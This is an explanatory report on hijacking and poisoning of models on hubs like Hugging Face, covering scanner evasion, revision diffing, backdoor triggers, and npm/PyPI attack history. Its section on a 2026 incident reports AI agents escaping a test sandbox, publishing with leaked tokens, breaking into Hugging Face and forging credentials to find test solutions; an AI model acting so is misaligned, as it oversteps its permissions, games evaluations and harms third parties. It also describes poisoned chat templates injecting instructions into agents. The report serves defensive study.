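Detection rates for malicious pickle files depend heavily on the test. Two studies from 2026 tested several of the same scanners. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case used an independent collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, and then 41 malicious models they had found themselves on Hugging Face. Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 malicious models to evade scanners, and also used 3,000 popular models that they assumed were harmless.

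| Scanner | Independent collection: caught | Independent collection: false alarms | 41 models from Hugging Face: caught | 3,000 evasive models: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 94% | 6% | 56% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 29% | 0% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | 93% | Not tested |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

PickleScan looks excellent on the independent collection but useless on the evasive models. The collection consists of samples that were already known, so scanner developers have had time to adapt to them. An attacker can run the free scanners before uploading a file and keep adjusting it until they report nothing. A patient attacker's file would therefore be more like the evasive models than the known samples, which are closer to what a careless attacker would produce.

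The last column is also harsh because the 3,000 models are variations on only three techniques. All three require the victim to install or download something extra, which some users would refuse to do. Users would be more likely to agree if the attacker had stolen the publisher's account and could put the request in the genuine model card.

Fickling's perfect score in the last column is worth little because the tool also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless models (94%). With so many false alarms, users have no reason to act on its warnings.

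Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded examples of each of the three techniques to Hugging Face. The hub's own pickle check marked two as suspicious, but the other four scanners flagged none, so one technique passed all five. Ali and Case tried 29 evasion methods that other researchers had published, and the best of the four scanners in the table caught 19.

Lengthening the scanners' lists of forbidden functions would not solve this, because harmless models use many of the same functions. When Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 models from their large scan, the tools together flagged 565, and manual checking confirmed eight of those as malicious. With about 70 false alarms for every malicious model, a user who sees a warning on a famous publisher's model has good reason to assume it is false.

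The opposite approach is to allow only what a model is known to need. A research tool called PickleBall works out which functions a library needs and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious files in the independent collection, but it also stopped 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

### Watching what a model does

A scanner can load the model in an isolated environment and record what it does, instead of reading the file. Ali and Case built such a system, ModelShield, and published their results in November 2026. It loads and runs a model while recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. It also works out which calls came from the model and which from the surrounding software. Then it compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and sending the same amount of data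 to an outside address.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in the independent collection. It caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones, or 56%, which is far fewer than PickleScan. Ali and Case traced the reasons for the 37 misses:

- 23 files ran but did nothing harmful, and most of them only printed a message;
- nine needed software that the test machine lacked, including four that targeted Windows;
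- four were broken and failed before doing anything;
- one contained no malicious code and was in the collection by mistake.

The system would do better than 56% against working malware, since many of the samples were researchers' harmless demonstrations. It caught five of the nine once the missing packages were installed. But it did fail on the four Windows files, and an attacker could write code that acts only on a particular system.

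The researchers also scanned 145,000 recent models from Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle, and found the 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelShield scores 100% on those 41 by definition, because the set contains only models it had caught, and this biases the comparison with other scanners in its favor. In the fairer check on 10,000 models, ModelShield caught five of the eight confirmed cases.

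One of the 41 gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. In the three days it stayed up, it was downloaded 108 times, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Its weight file was about 10 kilobytes, while a model of its stated type would need roughly 300 megabytes.

Pradhan and colleagues got similar results with a different run-time tool, ModelTracer. It caught 89% of their 3,000 evasive models and flagged none of the harmless ones. Running the model does not guarantee this precision, though. A third tool, DynaHug, flagged every file in the independent collection, harmful or not.

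A handful of machines could scan new Hugging Face repositories as fast as they appear. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy could process about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face grew by roughly 2,700 public models a day between October 2025 and November 2026. But a takeover changes an existing repository, so the hub would also have to scan every update. ModelShield's tests excluded weight files larger than 5 GB.

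Run-time detection covers only attacks on the computer running the model. A model with a poisoned template or altered weights makes the same system calls as the genuine one. Both read files, do arithmetic and return text, and the operating system's records don't show whether that text is wrong.

### What does a comparison with the previous revision reveal?

All these tools inspect files, and a file looks the same whether the publisher or a thief uploaded it. Only a signature or a similar record could tie a file to the real publisher. But a hijacked repository has a trustworthy earlier version to compare the update with, which an attacker's own new repository would lack.

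For text files, this comparison is powerful. Git can show every line that changed in a Python script, a settings file or a separate chat template. Some changes are suspicious whatever the new lines contain:

- a repository that never had Python code gains some;
- the settings file starts to refer to code in another repository;
- a pickle file replaces a safetensors file;
- the model card asks users to install a new package.

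A scanner that checks only the new version has to determine whether a Python file is malicious. Someone comparing versions can ask the easier question of why a model that worked without Python code for three years needs it now. The comparison also filters out many false alarms, because a warning that also applied to the previous version is probably not a sign of a takeover.

Reviewing code changes works less well when the publisher makes them often. An attacker could hide a few harmful lines in what looks like a routine update, and a reviewer would need to understand the code to notice them.

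In GGUF, the template is inside the weight file, so an ordinary Git comparison won't show changes to it. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the file users download contains a poisoned one. A reviewer has to download the old and new files, extract the template from each, and compare them.

For weights, Git shows only that the file is different. A user can load both versions and subtract one from the other to see which layers changed and by how much. This would catch crude tampering. For example, an update that changed only one layer, as the technique behind PoisonGPT does, would deserve an explanation. But honest developers sometimes retrain only part of a model, and an attacker can make small changes everywhere to look like ordinary retraining. The subtraction also doesn't show how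 the new weights will change the model's behavior.

The remaining option is to give both versions the same inputs and compare the answers. This can reveal a change that affects ordinary use, such as a speech model that no longer reads out the text correctly. A backdoor with a trigger is different, because the two versions may behave identically until the trigger appears. If a fraction p of normal inputs contains the trigger, the chance that a test with n randomly chosen inputs includes it at least once is:

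1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the backdoor's trigger occurs in one message out of 100,000. A test with 1,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including it, and even a test with 100,000 messages has only a 63% chance. A service that handles a million messages a day would set off the backdoor about ten times a day.

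## Has a trusted publisher's account been hijacked to spread a harmful model?

No confirmed case of a trusted publisher's account being hijacked to spread a harmful model was publicly known on 6 December 2026. Most of the published research concerns Hugging Face, so the lack of cases is weaker evidence about other sources of models, such as ModelScope, Kaggle, Civitai (a site for image-generation models) and the online library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

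Parts of such an attack have happened. Researchers have gained control of well-known accounts without harming anyone, AI agents have published with other people's leaked tokens, and criminals have spread harmful models from accounts of their own:

| Event | Whose account? | Did users receive a harmful model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso's token search, November 2023 | Existing publishers, including Meta | No |
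| Uploads by OpenAI's agents, May 2026 | Existing users whose tokens had leaked | None known |
| Copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, May 2026 | The attacker's own | Yes |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | The hub's own systems, and users whose tokens had leaked | None known |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October 2026 | The attacker's own | Yes |
| Kokoro demonstration, November 2026 | An existing publisher | No |
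| Five GGUF models, November 2026 | The attackers' own | Yes |
| Malware built by an AI agent, November 2026 | The attacker's own | None known |

### Uploads with other people's tokens, May 2026

On 26 May 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's research projects found six Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report on its agents' activity, the agents used one token to commit a file to a repository associated with the token owner's account and to request a new private dataset. They also set up a small app on Spaces that relayed their traffic to the internet, and then a second relay under another user's account.

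This was account takeover, because the agents published as existing users without permission. They were trying to obtain a particular file, not to attack those users' followers. OpenAI describes new repositories and relay apps, not changes to a model that other people were using. OpenAI did not name the users, so it is unclear whether anyone else relied on their work.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

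Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and turned off its usual misuse filters to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages. The test was based on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and went looking for them.

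On 10 July an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on the hub. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on an improvised message board, where other agents could pick them up. The agents then attacked the servers that read uploaded datasets so that Hugging Face can show users their first rows:

1. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset file that referred to another file on whatever machine opened it. When Hugging Face's server prepared the first rows, it returned its own environment variables, which included credentials. The agent had not yet run any code there.
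2. Later that day an agent put a command in a dataset's settings, in a place where Hugging Face's software would execute it. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of these servers.
3. The agents used the servers' credentials to move further in. In under 13 hours they went from running code in a single container to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that Hugging Face manages together.
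4. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal chat, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents spent roughly the last two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

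After the first break-in, the agents rarely needed another software flaw. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) traces nearly every later step to credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine, or to permissions broader than necessary. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the suspicious signals but failed to raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty.

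Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI linked the activity to its own test on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### Could the agents have changed a public model?

They had several kinds of access that might have helped them do so:

- **Users' tokens.** With any of the 14 leaked tokens, an agent could publish as the token's owner. One GPT-5.6 agent created a new repository with a user's exposed credentials.
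- **A signing key.** Hugging Face's services used this key to recognise genuine identity tokens, so the agents could make tokens instead of stealing them. They used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Nothing that user did with passwords or tokens could have prevented this.
- **Hugging Face's source code.** The agents could write to a few of the company's internal code repositories. They modified one and opened a draft pull request, which started an automated build job. Hugging Face's rules blocked malicious edits to the build scripts, and nobody merged or released the change.

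The forged token in that download was for reading files. According to trackr.live, forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried, but other services might have rejected them. It is therefore uncertain whether the signing key would have let the agents upload a model under any publisher's name.

In its first announcement, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had found its published software packages and container images clean. In its later reconstruction, the company concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

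This is good evidence that the agents did not change public models. The investigators could compare Hugging Face's own logs with logs they had recovered from a machine the agents used as a base, and OpenAI later did its own examination of the events. An ordinary change to a model would also have left a commit in the repository's history.

The finding does not mean the agents were unable to change one. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach distinguishes the access the agents obtained from the changes that reached the public. For example, Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its credential stores, but the agents still read one record containing 136 keys. The finding also depends on which actions investigators could recover. An upload made with a user's valid token would be especially easy to miss, because the hub would record it as a normal commit by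 that user.

The agents' goal is also somewhat reassuring, because altering a public model would not have given them the test solutions. But they did replace files under a trusted name when it helped with the test. Inside OpenAI's network, an agent made Artifactory store a container image under the name of a trusted image, so that a machine in the test would run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

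### Harmful models from the attackers' own accounts

The criminals who spread harmful models in 2026 took a simpler approach. They opened accounts and published models that looked useful.

The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter had about 244,000 counted downloads in May, but it could infect only people who ran its script. The Hacker News (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar script, all from an account called `anthfu`. Most of their names included the name of a popular model family, such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

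The fake Qwen2 models required less action from the victim. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the user had permitted remote code, the attacker's program ran before the library tried to load a model.

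The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When the findings came out, a copy of the main repository was still available under another name.

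The GGUF campaign of November is the closest of the four to a malicious update. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), a new account, `Mir2k`, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release. The other two were working models that already carried the hidden remote-access program, but their chat templates were still clean.

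On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates twice. The first version told users to run a command that looked for the model file in their Downloads folder. The second version's command searched all their folders, so it would also work if they had moved the file. Someone who downloaded a model on 24 November would have had the hidden program, but not the template that prompted them to start it unless they downloaded the file again.

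This shows why checking a model only at first download is not enough. A reviewer who looked only at the template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong, although checking the file's length against its contents could have revealed the hidden program. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

The other three GGUF models came from an account called `timdedid` and targeted AI agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. This could only work if the user had given the agent permission to run commands.

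The five models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November, 1,946 of them from `Mir2k`. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a file identical to one of them still available from another hub, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

The malware that JFrog found on 24 November came from an AI agent built for hacking. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent published a fake Llama model from a new account, tested it and accidentally uploaded its own passwords and keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model under a different name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

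### Why is there no known case?

A stolen account could reach far more people than these campaigns did. Kokoro gets about 430,000 counted downloads a day. At that rate, it passes the five GGUF models' combined total in about eight minutes and that of the most popular fake Qwen2 repository in about an hour and a half. Download counts are unreliable, but the gap is so large that either attackers must have some reason for not using stolen accounts this way, or defenders must have some reason for not having seen it.

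The most likely reason is that new accounts cost almost nothing and work well enough. An attacker who loses one can open another within hours and fake the likes and downloads that make it look popular. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. This approach requires no stolen credentials and avoids the risk that a publisher will notice the change.

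However, the returns may be modest. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet in the Qwen2 campaign received about $5,000. The 31 repositories had just over 32,000 downloads, so the attacker made roughly 16 cents per download. That might satisfy someone with almost no costs, but an attacker who wanted access to a particular company would have much more to gain from an account the company already trusted.

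Attackers with stolen credentials may also prefer to use them on npm or PyPI, where they have repeatedly hijacked popular packages. An npm package can run code as soon as someone installs it, which a safetensors model usually can't do. If malware on a developer's laptop finds both an npm token and a Hugging Face token, the thief will probably try the npm token first. This is a plausible inference from how the two systems work rather than from evidence of what thieves do.

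It seems less likely that attackers stay away because so many people watch popular repositories. Attention helped expose the Privacy Filter copy, which HiddenLayer noticed while it was near the top of the trending list. But Hugging Face's systems did not flag the change of control over Kokoro's account, whose owner had not updated the model for a year and a half.

Finally, a takeover may have happened without anyone recognising it. Scanners do not detect backdoors in the weights, and users expect publishers to change weights without much explanation. Unauthorised uploads can also escape public notice. OpenAI described the ones in May only after it had investigated the July intrusion. A small publisher who regained a stolen account might restore the files without telling anyone.

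A simple formula shows how much the lack of known cases can tell us. If k takeovers have happened, and each has an independent chance d of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is:

(1 − d)ᵏ

Suppose there have been five takeovers. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be only 3%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 59%. Hearing about none is therefore fairly good evidence against a series of takeovers that installed miners or password stealers, which tend to get noticed, but poor evidence about hidden changes to weights.

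Hidden changes would suit a patient attacker, such as a spy or saboteur, better than a thief. A thief needs the malware to do something profitable, which usually leaves traces such as unexpected network traffic or a busy graphics card. On present evidence, the ease of creating fake accounts explains the behaviour of ordinary criminals well. It explains much less about attackers with specific targets, who are also the most likely to make hidden changes.

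### What evidence would settle it?

Hugging Face probably already has some of the most useful information, and could publish how many accounts it has returned to their owners after a takeover and what the intruders did with them. If intruders often used stolen accounts to read private models or post spam, they must have been able to publish harmful updates and chosen not to. If hardly any accounts were stolen, the explanation would have more to do with how few credentials attackers obtain.

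Researchers could plant decoy tokens for npm and Hugging Face in the same places and record which ones thieves try first. The decoys should belong to accounts that look established, because a thief who finds an empty account has nothing to exploit. To test how closely people watch popular models, a publisher could, with the hub's agreement, make a harmless but unexplained change to one and measure how long it takes for anyone to ask about it.

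If Hugging Face set stricter rules for new accounts that made fake ones harder to create, and takeovers then increased, that would support the idea that attackers had previously found fake accounts good enough.

The hub could look for unnoticed takeovers by asking publishers to confirm that they made each past change to the weights of their most popular models. This would check who uploaded each file, so nobody would need to find a backdoor in it. Downloads are so concentrated that checking a small part of the hub would cover most of its use. Some owners would not reply or would not remember, and the hub could examine their models more closely.

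## What do attacks on npm and PyPI maintainers show?

npm and PyPI are the main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. A package's maintainer uploads each new release, and other developers' tools download it automatically, along with any other packages it needs.

Criminals have repeatedly hijacked trusted packages on npm and PyPI and infected the people who use them. Nobody is known to have done this with a trusted model, so the package attacks are the best available guide to how a takeover on a model hub might unfold, at least where packages and models work alike.

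### Passwords, expired domains and a fake support email

On 12 July 2018 an attacker logged in to npm as a maintainer of ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code. The maintainer had reused the password on other websites and had not turned on two-factor login. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) reports that the attacker published malicious versions of two packages, `eslint-scope` and `eslint-config-eslint`. When installed, either one sent the attacker the user's `.npmrc` file, which usually contains tokens for publishing on npm.

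One reused password could therefore have led to many more stolen accounts. Trend Micro's *ESLint Submodules Hacked* gives an estimate of 4,500 affected users, although npm believed on the day that the number was very small. Without waiting to find out whose tokens the attacker had, npm cancelled every token issued before 12:30 UTC that day, according to its *Compromised version of eslint-scope published* (2018). A model hub could do the same in an emergency, but every training job and app that relied on a cancelled token would stop working until its owner replaced it.

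The 2022 attack on `ctx`, a small Python package, closely resembles the Kokoro demonstration, except that the attacker carried out the attack. The maintainer's email address used an expired domain. According to the times in Durbin's *Incident Report* (2022), someone registered the domain on 14 May and reset the maintainer's PyPI password 12 and a half minutes later. They deleted the original releases and uploaded malicious copies that collected users' environment variables.

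SoS-VO's *PyPI Served Malicious Version of Popular 'Ctx' Python Package* reports that `ctx` had received no update since December 2014 but still had about 22,000 downloads a week. The Daily Swig put total downloads of all the affected packages at about three million, though only recent downloads were dangerous. By Hugging Face's count, Kokoro gets more than a hundred times as many downloads as `ctx` did.

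Zahan and colleagues had already measured this weakness on npm in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021). They collected maintainers' email addresses from each package's information file, checked whether the domains were for sale, and found 2,818 maintainers with expired domains. Some of these accounts were probably safe because the maintainer had turned on two-factor login or registered with a different address, but the researchers also thought they might have missed some maintainers. Hugging Face doesn't publish a similar list of addresses, so outsiders could not easily repeat the measurement there, though the company could do so with its own records.

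Two-factor login did not prevent the attack on `chalk` and `debug`, two npm packages that a huge number of other packages use. In September 2025 their maintainer received an email, seemingly from npm support, that asked him to update his two-factor details and linked to a fake site at `npmjs.help`. The security company Upwind reports that the attacker captured his username, password and a working one-time code.

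Palo Alto Networks' *Breakdown* reports that the attacker then published malicious updates to 18 packages. The packages had more than two billion combined downloads a week, according to Cycode's *npm debug / chalk supply-chain attack*. The added code ran in the browsers of people visiting affected websites and redirected their cryptocurrency payments to the attacker. A website was affected only if its developers built it with one of the new versions and put it online.

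A maintainer can also lose control of a package without any theft. In 2018 the maintainer of `event-stream`, a popular npm package he no longer used, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to look after it. The volunteer added a dependency that later carried code to steal Bitcoin from users of one wallet app, and more than two months passed before anyone noticed. Better passwords would not have prevented this, because the maintainer had given the volunteer permission to publish. The owner of a neglected model could make the same mistake.

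### Attacks through build systems

Ultralytics, a company known for its image-recognition models, publishes a Python package for training and running them. In December 2024 an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of the package. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, date the attack to 4–7 December.

The attacker started with GitHub Actions, the service that built Ultralytics' releases. It can cache files from one job to speed up later ones. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, explains that the attacker tampered with this cache, so a release could contain harmful code even though the public source code was clean. Later the attacker used a PyPI token that Ultralytics had failed to replace after an earlier leak. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*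 (2024) confirms this order of events and notes that the attack did not exploit a flaw in PyPI.

One warning sign was a difference between the package on PyPI and its source code on GitHub. Users can't check model weights this way because few people could afford to repeat the training run, and even a faithful repeat would rarely produce exactly the same weights.

In 2026, attackers twice took control of the releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) attributes the first attack, on 24 March, to the hijacking of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. The maintainers believe the attackers used Trivy to steal the credentials for LiteLLM's PyPI account. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

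Both versions searched the user's machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that the harmful code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also added a `.pth` file, which Python can run whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough.

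Sources disagree about how long these versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, but Integrity360, a security company, reports that PyPI did not block downloads until 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million in the previous month. At that rate, LiteLLM would have had about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes and nearly 400,000 in three hours. Both numbers are upper estimates, because some of those downloads would have been of older versions.

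LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their machines, which is sensible given the disagreement. The security company SOCRadar estimates that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organisations, but the attackers did not necessarily steal something from each of them.

The second attack began with a mistake in May. LiteLLM accidentally published the master key for the system that runs its AI agents. The company quickly removed the key from the public code but forgot to revoke it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

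1. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. It held a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.
2. The attacker used this access to run build jobs that revealed two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of the jobs.
3. On 21 October the attacker made the release system take its code from a lookalike repository, `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of `BerriAI/litellm`.
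4. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

LiteLLM normally required approval from an account that worked only on a device in its office. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release system then built, signed and published the malicious version.

The attack also affected LiteLLM's container images. Users can request an image by a label such as `latest` or `main-stable`, which the publisher can move to another image, much like the `main` branch of a model repository. LiteLLM had to remove these labels or point them back to clean images, and finished about an hour after PyPI blocked the package.

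### Worms, and the larger attacks of 2026

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the theft of maintainers' accounts. When a maintainer installed an infected package, the worm looked for publishing tokens on the machine and used them to release infected versions of that maintainer's own packages. Those releases then infected other maintainers' machines. The worm spread to hundreds of packages without the attacker having to choose each victim.

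Attackers have used variants of it ever since, and ManageEngine's *ChainDrop* describes the August 2026 wave as the latest. According to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), ChainDrop began in the GitHub account of a maintainer of `keyv`, a data storage package with about 127 million downloads a week. The attackers added harmful files to the code on GitHub and immediately made a release, so GitHub's build system certified the malicious packages as its own genuine builds.

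Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm worm blast radius*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported more than 1,300 versions in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), so the two must have counted differently. Microsoft found that the packages came from many unrelated publishers.

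ChainDrop affected far more packages than the phishing attack on `chalk` and `debug`, but its packages had about two billion downloads a month, while the 18 packages in the phishing attack had more than two billion a week. An attacker who takes over one well-chosen account can reach as many people as a worm that takes over dozens of accounts.

Some of the other victims in 2026 were large companies or AI developers:

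- In May a related worm infected more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the two was `mistralai`, the official package of the French company Mistral AI, which also publishes models.
- In June attackers put harmful code into 32 packages under Red Hat's official npm name, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*.
- In July Microsoft (2026) found malicious releases from AsyncAPI, a project whose packages help developers describe and build messaging systems.
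- In October a variant of ChainDrop reached the npm package of Tensorlake, as Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports.

*Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Amazon traced four of these attacks on npm to a North Korean hacking group rather than to ordinary criminals. Such a group would also have the resources to wait for access to a particular model publisher, although nobody has reported one doing so.

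### How did people notice the attacks?

Most of the malicious packages whose timing is known lasted for hours:

| Attack | How long the packages were available | What gave the attack away | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eslint-scope`, 2018 | Until about an hour after the first report | A user suspected a virus | Trend Micro |
| `ctx`, 2022 | About ten days | Several people reported it | The Daily Swig |
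| Ultralytics, 2024 | More than 12 hours | The package did not match its source code, and processors ran at full load | Schulz and colleagues |
| `chalk` and `debug`, 2025 | About two hours | A security company detected the new code | Palo Alto Networks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to three hours | The malware crashed a researcher's computer | LiteLLM and Integrity360 |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | A security researcher examined the release | The Hacker News |

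Some attacks were discovered quickly because the attackers made mistakes. A bug in the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 made it keep starting copies of itself until a researcher's machine ran out of resources. Without the bug, the malware might have gone undetected for longer.

The attack on `ctx` lasted longest. Nobody was maintaining the package, and it had fewer users than the others. The lack of a maintainer would also be a disadvantage for a neglected model, even one with many more users.

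Several companies now inspect new npm and PyPI releases within minutes and compete to report malware first. Similar companies are starting to examine models, but a changed weight file gives them far fewer clues than changed code does. The attack on `chalk` lasted two hours, but a hijacked model would probably take longer to discover.

### How do packages and models differ?

The registries and model hubs differ in several ways that affect how a malicious update spreads:

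| | npm and PyPI packages | Models on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Can a publisher overwrite a release? | No. A changed file needs a new version number on npm or a new filename on PyPI | Not a commit, but the publisher can move `main` or a tag to different files |
| Do users normally lock versions and hashes? | npm does it by default; Python's `pip` doesn't | Rarely, and the usual loading code doesn't do it for them |
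| What runs during installation or loading? | Installation scripts in some packages; the rest of the code runs when a program uses it | Nothing in a safetensors file; Python code if the user permits it; possibly commands in a pickle file |
| Can a person read the change? | Usually, unless someone has disguised or compiled the code | Yes for scripts, settings and templates; no for weights |
| How do withdrawals and warnings reach users? | The registry blocks the release, and tools check projects against public lists of bad versions | The hub disables the repository or labels a file, but there are no routine advisories that list bad revisions |
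| Where do developers record what they depend on? | In a standard file that tools can read | In source code, settings files or an optional tag on a model's page |

Package registries such as npm and PyPI most resemble model hubs in the risks their publishers face. On both kinds of site, one credential can control files that thousands of machines download automatically. Attackers can use leaked tokens, phishing pages, expired domains and badly protected build systems against model publishers in much the same way as against package maintainers, because getting into an account doesn't depend on what kind of file they upload afterwards.

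Running `pip install litellm` without specifying a version normally fetches the newest release, just as loading a model without specifying a revision fetches the newest commit. Some victims of the March attack had never asked for LiteLLM but received it because another package they installed needed it and accepted any version. Similarly, a person can receive a hijacked model through a tool that uses it by default.

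npm protects many users with a lockfile. When a developer first installs a package, npm writes down its exact version and a hash of its contents, and does the same for every other package it needs. Later installations from the lockfile get the same files, even if an attacker has published something newer. The same principle protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March 2026, because its developers had pinned their dependencies.

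Download counts exaggerate the reach of attacks like the one on `chalk` and `debug`. At two billion downloads a week, those packages would have had about 24 million downloads in two hours, but many of those would have been older, clean versions specified in projects' lockfiles. A lockfile doesn't protect developers who update during an attack, because npm would then record the malicious version in the lockfile and keep installing it.

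Models need this kind of protection more than packages do, but they have less of it. An installed package normally stays the same until someone reinstalls or updates it, but a program that loads a model from `main` while online checks for a newer commit each time it starts and downloads it if there is one.

The rule against overwriting releases also forced the attacker who replaced the releases of `ctx` to give the malicious copies new filenames. OSV's *PYSEC-2022-199* (2022), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 11 malicious versions, starting with `0.1.2-1`. Developers can check the version on their machine against this list. Model files usually keep their names when they are updated, so only the commit hash shows which version a user has.

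An equivalent entry for a model could list the malicious commit hashes, and a tool could search each machine's cache for them. This would help only if people published such entries routinely and programs checked them. Even package advisories have gaps. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports on eight malicious packages, some without an advisory, with more than 40,000 downloads.

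Warnings are also useful only if users know what software they have. During the ChainDrop attack, Singapore's cyber security agency told organisations that use Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, to review their dependencies immediately. A company can do this fairly quickly when its package tools keep a list of them. It is harder for models, which many projects name only in their source code.

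Models are safer than packages in one respect, since every package contains code and a safetensors model usually gives an attacker no direct way to run any. Zahan and colleagues found that 33,249 npm packages, or 2.2% of those they examined, had scripts that run during installation. We can therefore learn a lot from the npm and PyPI record about thieves who want passwords, but very little about attackers who want to change a system's answers without being noticed.

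### How can a malicious package lead to a stolen model account?

Developers who train models have usually installed dozens of Python packages on the machine that holds their Hugging Face token. A malicious package that copies every environment variable, as `ctx` did, or searches files for secrets, as ChainDrop did, may take the token even if the attacker wasn't targeting Hugging Face.

Packages for AI developers, such as Ultralytics, LiteLLM and `mistralai`, are especially useful to an attacker who wants hub tokens. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral attack also lists Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking models' output, among the victims, and tells users to look for a file called `transformers.pyz`. The attackers may have chosen that name so that the file would look like part of Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which would not seem strange on an AI developer's machine.

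The attacks on npm and PyPI maintainers show that thieves have had access to machines that commonly hold hub tokens, though no published investigation has traced a model hijacking to a malicious package.

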